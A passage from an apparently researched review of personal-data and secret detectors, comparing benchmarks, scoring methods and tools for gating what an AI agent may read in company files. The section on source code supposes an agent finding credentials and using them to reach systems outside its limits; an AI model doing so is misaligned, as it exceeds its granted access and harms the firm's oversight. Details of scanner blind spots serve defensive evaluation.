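### Eight categories scored against 51 types

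Privacy Filter has eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. To score it on REDACT, evaluators must map these to 51 types, so one useful detection can count as several errors.

Suppose an invented record contains "Maria Lopez, passport X4471920". REDACT's rules require three labels for a full name, covering the whole name, the given name and the family name. With the passport number, the record has four reference items. Privacy Filter marks the name as a person and the passport number as an account number, and the evaluator translates these labels into "full name" and "account number".

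| Reference item | Translated detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full name: Maria Lopez | Full name | Correct |
| Given name: Maria | None | Missed |
| Family name: Lopez | None | Missed |
| Passport number: X4471920 | Account number | Missed, and one false alarm |

One of the two detections is correct, so precision is 50%. One of the four reference items has a match, so recall is 25% and F1 is 0.33. Yet redacting the two detected spans would remove all the personal data in the record. REDACT's actual translation may accept more matches than this one, but no translation can recover a distinction the detector did not make.

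Translating a benchmark's labels into a detector's broader categories raises scores. In OpenAI's own test, de Bourcy and colleagues merged twelve of the benchmark's types, including passports, tax numbers and bank accounts, into Privacy Filter's single category for account numbers. A passport number that the model mistook for a bank account therefore counted as correct. They also excluded types that had no counterpart among the model's eight categories, so failing to cover those types did not lower its score.

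Which score is better depends on how the firm will use the detector. If the firm blocks every file that contains personal data, it doesn't matter whether the detector mistakes a passport number for a bank account number. If the agent may read names but not passport numbers, the firm needs a score that counts a detection as correct only when the detector identifies the right type of data.

### PIIBench and SPY

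PIIBench contains about 2.4 million short texts labeled with 48 types of personal data. Jha tested eight detectors on 1,398 of the texts and counted a detection as correct only if its boundaries and type both matched the label. Presidio had the highest F1, at 0.1385. Piiranha, a model trained specifically to find personal data, scored 0.0463.

These scores partly reflect how the ten datasets were merged. The datasets used more than 80 labels between them, and Jha's translation of those labels into shared types put age, height and eye colour in the same type as people's names. It also kept "person" and "name" as separate types, so a detector that marks a name as a person may get the type wrong. The most common type, with 873 of the 3,383 items in the test, consists of tags from company accounts, such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data.

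Presidio found none of the accounting tags and about 430 of the other items, so removing the tags would raise its recall only from 12.7% to about 17%. Email addresses have a nearly universal format, but Presidio's F1 on them was only 0.13 on PIIBench. On another benchmark, SPY, it found about 92% of the marked email addresses. This large gap suggests that problems with PIIBench's labels, or with aligning detections to them, explain much of the low score.

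Later tests on PIIBench support the same conclusion. Tyagi and colleagues scored detection character by character. A version of DeBERTa, a small language model, that they had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) reached an F1 of 0.785, more than twice Privacy Filter's score. A model can apparently learn much of what PIIBench counts as personal data, even where the benchmark's labels are odd.

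*SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) defines personal data much more narrowly, counting only details about the text's author. The language model Llama-3-70B wrote 4,491 medical consultations and 4,197 legal questions with placeholders for seven types of personal data, and software replaced the placeholders with invented details. The model then added names, addresses and other details unrelated to the author.

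Detectors that mark everyone's details score lower under this definition. On the legal questions, Presidio found 79% of the authors' names (its recall), but only 18% of the names it flagged belonged to authors (its precision). Llama-3-70B, which had written the texts, had a recall of 69% and a precision of 65% when Savkin and colleagues used it as a detector. A DeBERTa model trained on the medical texts did much better, with a recall of 93% and a precision of 87%. The consulting firm might well want to protect the other people's names too, and then many of Presidio's "false alarms" would be correct.

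Three teams have tested Privacy Filter on SPY. De Bourcy and colleagues scored tokens, while Uppala scored spans and required exact boundaries. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) required both exact boundaries and the right type.

| Test | What must match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Bourcy and colleagues, both subjects | Tokens | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
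| Uppala, medical | Boundaries | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 |
| Uppala, legal | Boundaries | 0.314 | 0.814 | 0.453 |
| Zaratiana and colleagues, medical | Boundaries and type | 0.271 | 0.671 | 0.386 |
| Zaratiana and colleagues, legal | Boundaries and type | 0.250 | 0.640 | 0.360 |

The teams used different samples, so scoring may not explain the whole difference. Still, a buyer could see a correct F1 of either 0.545 or 0.360 for the same model on the same benchmark.

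### OpenAI's test of Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is small enough to run on a laptop. It scored an F1 of 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages, with 94% precision and 98% recall. After corrections to the benchmark's labels, its F1 was 0.974.

These corrections mostly reduced the number of false positives counted against Privacy Filter. De Bourcy and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a newer language model, to review the spans that Privacy Filter had marked but the benchmark had not. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as real personal data, and the team stopped counting those as errors. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. The team tried a similar review of spans that the benchmark had marked but Privacy Filter had not, but made no changes because people agreed with only 85% of the language model's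 decisions. Nobody looked for personal data that both the benchmark and Privacy Filter had missed, so the true recall could be lower than the reported 98%.

Other labels in the same family of datasets are also doubtful. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, used a language model to relabel a later dataset from AI4Privacy, the publisher of PII-Masking-300k. In five types, including passport and card numbers, 59–86% of the positive examples appeared only in the original labels. One example was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the original labels mark as containing a passport number. When two newer language models were used to check a sample of these disagreements, their answers matched the new labels about 70% of the time. The original labels therefore seem to contain many errors, but the new ones are not a reliable standard for measuring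 accuracy either.

OpenAI's stress tests show that the model depends heavily on nearby words. It found 92% of phone numbers when a clue such as "my home landline number is" came before the number, 57% when the clue came after, and 32% when there was no clue. It found only 41% of addresses even when a clue came first. The model could therefore miss many more phone numbers in a list without headings than in a letter.

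Results in other languages depend heavily on the test. De Bourcy and colleagues report F1 scores from 0.758 for Hausa to 0.933 for Portuguese on synthetic personal data. Uppala found only 0.027 for Ukrainian and 0.038 for Farsi on a benchmark of names in encyclopedic and news text. Many of those names probably belong to public figures, whom Privacy Filter is designed to leave unmarked. This can't fully explain the low scores, because English scored 0.397 on the same benchmark, but it makes them poor evidence of how the tool would perform on Ukrainian staff records.

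A much smaller test gave another low result. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that Privacy Filter scored 0.587 on the 100 synthetic examples that come with it. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms. Privacy Filter is supposed to mark a date only if the date identifies a private person, which is hard to judge from a short text.

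### Trading precision for recall

Users can change how readily Privacy Filter marks text. Like Graehl's named-entity model, it scores each token, then picks the valid sequence of labels with the highest total score. Six settings raise or lower that total when the sequence starts, continues or ends a span, or stays outside one.

Suppose the token "4427" scores 2.0 as ordinary text and 1.2 as an account number. With all six settings at zero, the decoder leaves it unmarked. If the user adds 1.0 for starting a span, the account number score rises to 2.2 and the decoder marks the token. The same change applies to every token, so the decoder also marks an ordinary word with those scores for text and name as a name. As a result, recall rises and precision usually falls.

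Sources disagree about whether the default setting favours precision or recall. Tonic.ai, which sells a competing detector called Textual, wrote in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026) that OpenAI deliberately tuned the default for precision. The model card describes how to favour either one, but not which one the default favours. On most of the personal-data benchmarks in Uppala's test, the default had a recall of 70–85% and a precision of 31–54%. On Tonic's documents, its precision was 77–85%, while its recall was 10% on web pages and 38% on health records.

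Both results can be right, because precision and recall depend on the text, its labels and the settings. For example, SPY's narrow definition produces many false alarms, while Tonic's web pages contain formats that the model tends to miss. A firm therefore can't choose a safe setting from the words "high precision" or "high recall" in a product description.

Better settings can improve accuracy considerably. Tyagi and colleagues raised Privacy Filter's F1 on PIIBench from 0.325 to 0.513 by choosing a threshold on separate validation data, without retraining the model. Tonic tried 30 settings on four short examples and got the model to find 14 of 15 items, but it then made five times as many detections and marked words such as "our" and "please" as people. Tonic had picked these examples to illustrate Privacy Filter's failures, so raising recall would probably cause fewer false detections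 on ordinary text.

Anyone who changes the settings should also check that they work in the expected direction. Software Mansion's *Interface*, documentation for a third-party library that runs Privacy Filter, contradicts itself on this point. It states that negative values discourage a change of label, but also that a negative value for starting a span makes the model start spans more readily.

Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, chose thresholds under conditions closer to the consulting firm's problem. They ran each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and set its threshold to keep the share of conversations it flagged below a fixed limit. They then compared the detectors' recall at those thresholds. The firm could do the same with a sample of harmless files, using as its limit the largest share of them it is willing to block.

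### Comparisons by companies that sell detectors

Tonic compared its own detector, Textual, with Privacy Filter on more than 500 web pages, health records, legal documents and call transcripts. Textual's F1 ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, and Privacy Filter's from 0.18 to 0.65. Tonic also supplied the documents and their labels.

The choice of documents probably explains much of Textual's lead. Tonic had trained Textual on documents like those its customers send, while Privacy Filter had no such training. When Tonic fine-tuned Privacy Filter on 2,000 labelled documents from the same four areas, Privacy Filter matched Textual's score of 0.95 on health records. On web pages, it was still ten points behind after fine-tuning on 10,000 documents. Tonic concludes that training data matters more than the model. OpenAI also uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter internally, not the released one.

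The choice of data types can also favour a publisher. Hsu and Berlin's detector covers 12 types, including emails, phone numbers and card numbers, but not people's names or postal addresses. Names and addresses were the hardest types for Privacy Filter in Uppala's test, with average F1 scores of 0.40 and 0.49, compared with 0.78 for emails. Even if the Cisco comparison is accurate for the types it covers, a firm that needs to protect client names would learn little from it.

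In the same study, Hsu and Berlin's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons when scored against their own labels, but in 9 of 14 when scored against the benchmarks' original labels. They published both counts, which shows how much the labels matter and makes their comparison more useful than one that relies only on the publisher's labels.

Zaratiana and colleagues work at Fastino, which publishes GLiNER2-PII. Their model had the highest average F1 of five detectors on SPY, 0.471, compared with 0.373 for Privacy Filter. Still, GLiNER2-PII's precision was only about 35% under SPY's definition of PII. They reasonably avoided PII-Masking-300k because several public detectors had trained on it. But they describe SPY as "naturally occurring text", when Llama-3-70B generated it. Their result therefore shows that a detector trained on generated text works better than four others on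 different generated text, and provides no direct evidence about real documents.

### Which generation of models the results describe

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the newest general-purpose language model tested as a detector in these benchmarks, and most of the others are considerably older. Savkin and colleagues used Llama-3-70B, from 2024, and REDACT's other language model was GPT-4.1, from 2025. Uppala's August 2026 test used GPT-4o, from 2024, as its "frontier ceiling", although it had long since stopped being a frontier model.

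Recent papers have used newer models for tasks other than detection. Hsu and Berlin used GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 to judge disputed labels, and Tyagi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to write training examples. Neither paper gives a detection score for these models. *ReCoPII*, a Korean benchmark published in October 2026, still used GPT-4o-mini, along with K-EXAONE and Solar Pro 3. The results can't show how well the best models of late 2026 detect personal data. Those models may well do better, but a more capable model can still lose points if the benchmark defines personal data differently from the model's instructions.

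In *ReCoPII*, GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 0.607 on the synthetic test without examples, and 0.512 when its instructions included three labelled documents from another Korean dataset. With these examples, all three language models did worse on the synthetic test and better on the dataset the examples came from. The models seem to have picked up conventions from the examples that did not fit the synthetic test.

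The ranking of detectors also changes between benchmarks. In Uppala's test, GPT-4o beat Privacy Filter on both parts of SPY and on financial documents, but lost on three other datasets. On AI4Privacy's data, GPT-4o scored 0.543 to Privacy Filter's 0.855. Uppala's scoring required exact boundaries, which may have lowered GPT-4o's scores more on data with very regular formats. These results don't support a general claim that language models are better detectors than small specialised models. However, Presidio scored below Privacy Filter on all six datasets.

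### What generated text can show about company files

Generated text is useful for finding missing rules. The consulting firm could write a hundred invented files containing each type of data it wants to protect and run its detector over them. If the detector misses every staff number in simple, clear text, it will probably miss them in real files too. Success on the invented files is weaker evidence that the detector will work on real ones, which may contain scanning errors, unusual layouts or abbreviations the firm did not think to include.

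It can also isolate the effect of a single change, as OpenAI did when it moved the clue from before a phone number to after it. REDACT's software can hold the personal data fixed and vary only the language or format, but Vats and colleagues have not yet published results from this mode.

These benchmarks are much less informative about false alarms. REDACT's quality rules allow at most 0.5% of records to contain no personal data, which is at most 67 of its 13,427 records. That is far too few to estimate how often a detector would block a harmless file in each of 25 languages. Files without personal data can be much more common in real collections. Savkin and colleagues note that only 24% of the student essays in one public dataset contain any personal data. A detector that does well on REDACT could still block many of the other 76%.

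The benchmarks also don't show how much recall would change on real documents. Vats and colleagues have not measured whether detectors rank the same way on REDACT as on real text, partly because public collections of real personal data cover far fewer languages and types of data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) warns that synthetic data can inflate scores if it lacks the specialised language, errors and ambiguity of real text. Protegrity, another company that sells a detector, points out that industries use different formats for identifiers such as health insurance numbers. A detector may therefore have learned the formats in a public benchmark but not those in a particular client's files.

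## Detector accuracy on real documents, tables and code

Tests on real files are rarer than tests on generated text, because somebody has to read the files to find out what a detector missed. The available tests cover a few narrow collections, such as old scanned papers, the notes of one hospital and public source code. The consulting firm can't assume that the error rates in these tests apply to its own files, but it can learn which mistakes to look for.

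### Scanned pages from tobacco companies

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach audited 400,000 scanned pages made public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The pages date from roughly the 1950s to 2006. Two people checked about half of them for sensitive personal data, and one expert checked the rest. They found such data on 15,956 pages, which gives the 4.0% prevalence mentioned earlier.

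That figure covers home addresses but not business addresses. It also leaves out people's names, which appear on letterheads and distribution lists throughout the collection. Most of the pages are the first page of a longer document, so the share of whole documents with sensitive data could be higher.

Larson and Leach would have preferred to automate this work, so they tested four detectors on 1,773 of the annotated pages. All four received the same text, which Amazon's Textract software had extracted from the scans. The table shows how often each detector found each type of data, as a share of the pages that contain it. A dash means the detector does not support that type.

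| Type of data | Presidio | Google | Amazon | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Age | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Date of birth | – | 0.82 | – | – |
| Sex or gender | – | 1.00 | – | – |
| Seven other types | – | – | – | – |

The seven other types are place of birth, family status, home address, home telephone number, citizenship, religion and health. The detectors find addresses and telephone numbers, but they cannot tell home ones from office ones. A firm that blocks every file with an address in it would catch more home addresses than the table suggests, but it would also block every document with an address in its letterhead.

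Presidio has the best recall for Social Security numbers, but this is a poor guide to how many sensitive pages it would find. Of the recorded types, Presidio supports only Social Security numbers and ages, which appear 2,342 and 219 times in the whole collection. Even if each were on a separate page, they would account for only 16% of the 15,956 sensitive pages. Google's detector could find many more because it also supports dates of birth, which appear 12,800 times.

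Larson and Leach report no precision or false positive rate. A detector could reach 97% recall by flagging every nine-digit number, and their results would not show the false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the pages contain a Social Security number, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other pages would raise about 4,000 false alarms across the collection, compared with about 2,300 correct detections.

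Page layout caused many of the misses. As with the card numbers in a long spreadsheet, some detectors missed a number because its label was in a column heading far above it. They also missed numbers with no label, such as one in parentheses after a researcher's name. Language models did not solve this problem. Xu, Larson and Leach had tested several, partly on these pages, and they did worse on Social Security numbers than a pattern-based detector.

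Because the pages are old, a modern firm can draw only limited conclusions from the results. Employers at the time routinely used Social Security numbers to identify staff, so the numbers are probably more common in these pages than in recent files. The scans may also make detection harder, because text recognition software can misread a digit before the detector receives it. The audit doesn't separate these misreadings from the detectors' own mistakes.

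### Text lost before detection

*LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) measured how often text recognition tools fail to recover text from page images. It used 11,954 marked items on 500 page images from public business documents, including invoices, emails and letters. The most important were 4,315 names, contact details and reference numbers that could identify someone. Textract failed to recover 14.6% of those it could be tested on, and Tesseract, a free alternative, failed on 17.9%. A detector can't find text that is missing altogether, though it may still recognise a name with one wrong letter.

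The detectors also missed sensitive data because they did not support many of the benchmark's data types. Presidio and Amazon's detector each supported only 20.8% of the types, and Google's detector and Privacy Filter each supported 25.0%. Most of the unsupported types were reference numbers, such as customer and case numbers, which anyone with access to the right database can use to identify a person.

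The main result looks much worse than these figures, but it comes from a redaction test with strict scoring. Every system left at least one important item exposed on at least 96.8% of the pages that contained any. For each item, a system had to name the right type and draw a box whose overlap with the reference box was at least 75% of the area the two boxes covered together. A box that hid most of a name could still count as a miss.

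As with text spans, an imprecise boundary matters little to a firm that blocks whole files. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a tool for cropping and enlarging the image, failed to match 2,549 of the 4,315 important items, not counting mistakes about an item's type. For 98.9% of these failures, it drew a box that overlapped the item but did not fit well enough. It drew no overlapping box for only about 23 items. Some of the overlapping boxes may have been meant for a neighbouring item, so the number of missed items could be higher. Even so, the system might be good at deciding which pages to block.

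### Telling an office address from a home address

A detector that recognises addresses perfectly can still block files it should allow. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) tried to reduce these false alarms in tables by having a language model make two decisions about each column.

Suppose the consulting firm has two tables. "Supplier offices" has columns for company, address and opening hours, and "Staff emergency contacts" has columns for employee, address and next of kin.

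1. **Identify the type.** The model receives a column's name and five of its values. It classifies both address columns as addresses, because a street and a postcode look the same in either table.
2. **Judge the context.** The model then receives the table's headings, five sample rows and the types it has found. It should now rate the supplier addresses as not sensitive, because they belong to companies, and the staff addresses as sensitive, because they show where people live.

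The second step only checks columns that the first step flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover a column that the first step missed.

Telkamp and Hulsebos tested the method on 2,061 columns from 66 real tables, which they had labelled by hand.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Presidio | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 14B, type only | 0.57 | 0.97 |
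| Qwen3 14B, type then context | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini, type only | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini, type then context | 0.94 | 0.63 |

For every 100 sensitive columns, Google's tool would find 63 and raise about 56 false alarms. Qwen3 14B, an open-weight model from 2025, would find 97 after the first step, with about 73 false alarms. The second step would remove about 38 of those false alarms, but also three of the sensitive columns found in the first step.

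Most of the gain in recall over Google's tool therefore came from using a language model to identify types, and the second step mainly improved precision. When Qwen3 14B judged the whole table without first identifying types, its recall fell to 0.89, with a precision of 0.76.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Google and Presidio. The tables were anonymised, and the replacement values may not have matched the exact formats that pattern rules expect. Telkamp and Hulsebos also set Google's tool to report only matches it rated at least "Likely", and a lower setting might have raised its recall but lowered its precision.

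The language models also made mistakes. They recognised columns of general ID numbers but often judged them harmless, and they rated some columns of names as sensitive that people had labelled as not sensitive. They received only a few sample rows, so they could miss a comments column where only a few cells mention someone's illness.

The method is slow for a check that has to run while an agent waits. Google's tool took 0.16 seconds per column, GPT-4o-mini took 1.20 and Qwen3 14B took 1.62. If the columns ran one after another, a table with 30 columns would take about 5 seconds with Google's tool and 49 with Qwen3 14B. The smaller Qwen3 8B took 0.46 seconds per column, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.87. A firm could avoid the delay by scanning tables in advance, but the labels might then be out of date.

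### Identifiers that the human labels missed

Reference labels can also be wrong on real documents. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 100 cancer notes from a children's hospital in Texas. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes, and nearly three-quarters were dates.

| System | Precision | Recall |
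|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 96.4% | 57.4% |
| Patterns and a general named-entity model | 34.4% | 77.3% |
| TiDE, Stanford's system for medical notes | about 80% | 75.9% |
| OpenMed PII, a medical named-entity model | 69.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 88% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.3% | 96.0% |

The general named-entity model caused thousands of false alarms by marking drugs, diagnoses and body parts. TiDE normally receives a list of each patient's known identifiers, but Palacios and colleagues withheld it so that every system had the same input. On a second set of 49 notes from the same hospital, where more of the identifiers were of standard kinds, TiDE nearly caught up with the best language model, with an F1 of 0.866 compared with 0.894.

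Even the best model, Sonnet 4.6, missed identifiers that an outsider wouldn't recognise. Of the 211 identifiers it missed, 61 were specific to the hospital, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, the names of its buildings and staff pager numbers. When Palacios and colleagues named four such categories in the instructions, the model missed only 13 of the 61, but its precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7% because it also removed more ordinary medical text. Adding examples of text to leave alone raised precision to 82.9%. The team had developed these instructions on the same 100 notes, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

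The language models also flagged 414 items that the annotators had not marked, so these all counted as false alarms. An expert reviewed 49 and found that all were real identifiers, mostly abbreviations and the names of buildings and operating rooms. The annotators had missed these even though their training covered identifiers specific to the hospital.

The team then corrected the labels in the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, which raised the number of identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. With the original instructions, Sonnet 4.6's recall on these notes fell from 97.2% to 84.7% because it had found about 1,490 identifiers under either set of labels, missing almost all of the 227 new ones. With the improved instructions, its recall on the corrected labels was 98.1%.

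The team chose these ten notes for their disagreements, so they exaggerate the problem. The corrections cover only terms that a model flagged, so identifiers that both the models and the annotators missed remain unmarked. Still, a firm that measures a detector against its own reviewers' labels could make the same mistake. If the reviewers don't know that "Heron" is the code name of a client's merger, the detector's failure to flag it won't count as an error.

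Palacios and colleagues also tried 14 designs that combined several models or passes, and none had a better F1 than one pass with good instructions. A second step did help with tables in Telkamp and Hulsebos's method, probably because the model sees only one column at first and the whole table later. A model that removes identifiers from a note reads the whole note on the first pass, so a second pass gives it no new information.

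### Passwords and keys in source code

An agent that can read a code repository may find passwords and access keys there and could use them to reach systems outside its limits. Developers have long used scanners to find these secrets. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on 818 public repositories. Its benchmark, SecretBench, contains 4,457 distinct secrets that people had confirmed. In the table, recall is the share of these secrets that a scanner found at least once in the right repository.

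| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Unnamed commercial tool | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | Under 1% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | Under 1% | 67% |

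No scanner had both high precision and high recall. TruffleHog found 334 secrets that Gitleaks missed, so using both would have raised recall to about 95%. But TruffleHog would also have added about 91,000 alerts, 94% of them false.

Many false alarms came from rules that were too general. One rule treated any name ending in "key" or "token" as a secret, so it flagged placeholders such as "testkey". Some scanners also measure a string's entropy, or how varied its characters are, because random keys tend to score high. But TruffleHog gave "ThisIsAReallyLongString" a slightly higher entropy score than a string of random-looking letters and digits. Scanners missed real secrets because they lacked rules for some services or skipped some files. ggshield skipped HTML files to reduce false alarms, although HTML was one of the five file types with the most secrets.

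Gitleaks' high recall may partly reflect how the benchmark was made. *AssetHarvester* (2024), which presents another scanner, reports that SecretBench's secrets were collected using Gitleaks and TruffleHog, so a secret that neither tool could find was less likely to be included. *AssetHarvester* found 86 more secrets in the same repositories by tracing how data moved through the code.

These results are from 2023, and the scanners have changed since then. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested newer versions of Gitleaks and TruffleHog, and a scanner Mishra built herself. She generated keys that matched each scanner's rules and placed them in different kinds of code to see whether the surrounding text affected detection.

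Her own scanner found at least 99.76% of the keys in each of ten settings, but only 52.33% of those that ended in a hyphen. Some of its rules required a "word boundary" after the key, a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets another kind of character. There is no such boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark, so a rule for keys of a fixed length misses a key that ends in a hyphen if a quotation mark follows it. For one common type of key, about one in 64 real keys would end in a hyphen and be missed. Her first attempt at a fix made two rules fail completely on keys they had previously found, which she noticed only because she reran all the tests.

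Gitleaks accepted only certain characters after a key, so it missed most types of key when another character followed. TruffleHog was unaffected by the surrounding text but covered the fewest types of key.

Mishra does not rank the scanners by recall because the sample was too small for any difference to be statistically significant. The test had hundreds of keys but only ten types that all three scanners could be compared on, and a scanner generally found either all or none of a type. The ranking by false alarms reversed when she tested the scanners on 292,527 lines of real code instead of generated code, so a firm should measure false alarms on its own repositories.

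Tuning a scanner to one organisation can improve its results there. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compares nine scanners on 194 real credentials from working web applications. The best, SecretSifter, had a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 77.8%, while another scanner raised 1,402 false alarms. But a companion paper, *SecretSifter* (2026), states that the tool's author developed it in the organisation that supplied the test data, knowing which types of credentials to expect. The other scanners had no such tuning, so SecretSifter's lead would probably be smaller elsewhere.

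### Passwords in ordinary sentences

People also write passwords in notes and comments, where they may not look like keys. In *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025) searched the source files of 100,000 papers on the preprint site arXiv. Authors upload these files with their papers, and many of the files contain comments that don't appear in the PDF.

To choose a detector, the team wrote 300 snippets, 50 of which contained credentials, and hid them among real comments. TruffleHog found four of the 50 and raised many false alarms. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open-weight Qwen-2.5 72B each found all 50, with at most three false alarms. Some snippets gave a username and password in plain sentences, which suited language models much better than a scanner built to recognise key formats.

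The team then ran Qwen-2.5 72B on the real comments for about $50. It found 47 cases of exposed credentials, which people checked by hand. Nobody read all the comments, so the number of real credentials the model missed is unknown, and the perfect recall applies only to invented snippets.

Agents create more places where passwords and other secrets can leak. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular task. A skill's instructions can contain a password, or its code can print one, and the password then enters the agent's working context. According to the study, existing secret detectors don't cover these routes. A firm that scans only its code repositories would miss a password that a program prints while the agent is working.

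### Errors that recur

Companies that handle documents for lawsuits have had many of the same problems with business files. *"Out-of-the-Box" Scans for Sensitive Data*, a paper by O'Neill, Richards and Willis for the DESI VII workshop on searching electronic evidence, describes preliminary tests of commercial scanning tools. Recall and precision were both poor without adjustment, but small changes to the search rules often improved the results substantially. Sensitive data usually made up less than 5% of a collection, depending on the type.

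Their report is weak evidence on accuracy because it names no tools and gives no figures. They also worked for DiscoverReady, which sold a service that combined such tools with human review. But their explanations for the failures match the later studies. For example, they found that search indexes sometimes dropped punctuation, so a tool could not find Social Security numbers written with hyphens. They also argued that no standard product could find information that a company describes in its own terms.

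Four kinds of error appear in several of these sources, and each needs a different remedy.

| Error | Examples | What a firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| The detector has no rule for the type | Home addresses, case numbers, a hospital's abbreviations | List its own identifiers and add them to the rules or instructions |
| The rule depends on nearby text | Numbers far below their heading, keys that end in a hyphen | Test each rule with the same item in different surroundings |
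| The text never reaches the detector | Misread scans, dropped punctuation, skipped HTML files | Record what the detector could not read, and don't treat it as harmless |
| The detector finds the right type but misjudges it | Office addresses, placeholder keys | Have a model or a person judge the item in its context |

Language models helped most when a detector didn't cover a type of data or misclassified an item. They can't recover text that they never receive, and someone still has to specify which of a firm's private terms are sensitive.

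Because misses tend to cluster, a recall of 95% could mean that the detector finds nearly everything in most files but nothing in one kind of file, such as a staff form with an unusual layout. An agent whose task uses that kind of file could read all the sensitive data in it. The firm should therefore measure recall for each important type of document, as well as for the whole collection.

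## Confidential business content and disagreement among human reviewers

Most detectors tested so far look for personal data or passwords. A consulting firm may care at least as much about trade secrets, legal advice, merger plans and internal arguments over what to recommend. None of these has a fixed format, and competent reviewers can disagree about whether a document contains any. This makes the content harder to detect and a detector's accuracy harder to measure.

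### Secrets that no keyword identifies

*Sensitive Information Detection* (Neerbek, 2020) gives an example from the emails of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt after an accounting fraud. Lawyers wanted every document about "prepay transactions", a kind of commodity deal. One email about such a deal discussed letters of credit and cash margins but never used the word "prepay", so a keyword rule would miss it. The rule would also flag a contract in the same collection that used "prepaid" only to say who owed the railway's storage charges.

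Neerbek compared keyword methods with neural networks that read whole sentences, on four such topics. The best keyword methods averaged 78% accuracy, and the two kinds of neural network averaged 91% and 92%. A sentence's wording can therefore reveal a topic even when no single word does.

Even a whole sentence is sometimes not enough to show whether its content is confidential. American government agencies may withhold documents under the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal advice. Larooij and Graus (2026) explain in *To Redact, or not to Redact?* that a document must pass two tests. It must be predecisional, meaning that someone wrote it before a final decision to help the person deciding, and deliberative, meaning that it contains opinions or recommendations rather than settled policy. "The best option is to close the Leeds office" could pass both tests in an adviser's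 memo, but not in a later notice explaining the decision. A detector that receives only the sentence can't tell which document it came from.

Sensitivity can also change while the text stays the same. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2019), in *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, point out that the Brexit negotiations could make British officials' earlier comments more sensitive. A merger plan may become harmless once the companies announce it. Scanning the file again would not reveal either change, because the text is the same.

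### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, that accounts for many of these cases. It holds that people expect their information to flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting, as when a patient tells a doctor about an illness, rather than to stay secret from everyone. A flow that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the same information flows properly elsewhere.

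*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents in workplaces. It describes each flow by five parameters, which the table illustrates with an invented case from the consulting firm.

| Parameter | Example |
|---|---|
| Data subject | A client that wants to buy a company |
| Data type | The highest price the client would pay |
| Sender | The firm's agent |
| Recipient | The client's own negotiator |
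| Transmission principle (the terms of the sharing) | To prepare for the negotiation |

Sending the same message to the seller's negotiator would be a serious breach. If the theory is right, then "Is this file sensitive?" is an incomplete question. The file can show whom the information concerns and what kind it is, but usually not who will receive it next or on what terms. A single label such as Confidential does not distinguish between recipients.

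Context can also determine whether information that isn't about a person is sensitive. Telkamp and Hulsebos note that a hospital's coordinates may be harmless in one region but sensitive in a conflict zone.

### Categories that an organisation can write down

One reply is that an organisation can foresee most of its ordinary flows and write the permitted recipients into the label. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) does this for a medical clinic. A language model labels each document once, assigning it a sensitivity tier and listing the roles that may receive it. The tiers include "internal" for schedules and agendas and "clinical standard" for diagnoses and medications. Software with fixed rules then enforces the label, so a doctor and a receptionist can get different answers about the same file.

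Written rules can also settle recurring borderline cases. Under the rules Vats and colleagues wrote for REDACT, "Religion: Hindu" in an employee's record discloses something about a person, while the word "religion" in a hate speech policy does not.

This reply works well for flows that someone has thought of. The consulting firm could write a rule that only the project team may see a client's price limit, but someone would still have to decide whether a vague remark about the client's budget reveals that limit. If two people apply the rule separately and often disagree, it is too imprecise to test a detector against.

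### Raw agreement and kappa

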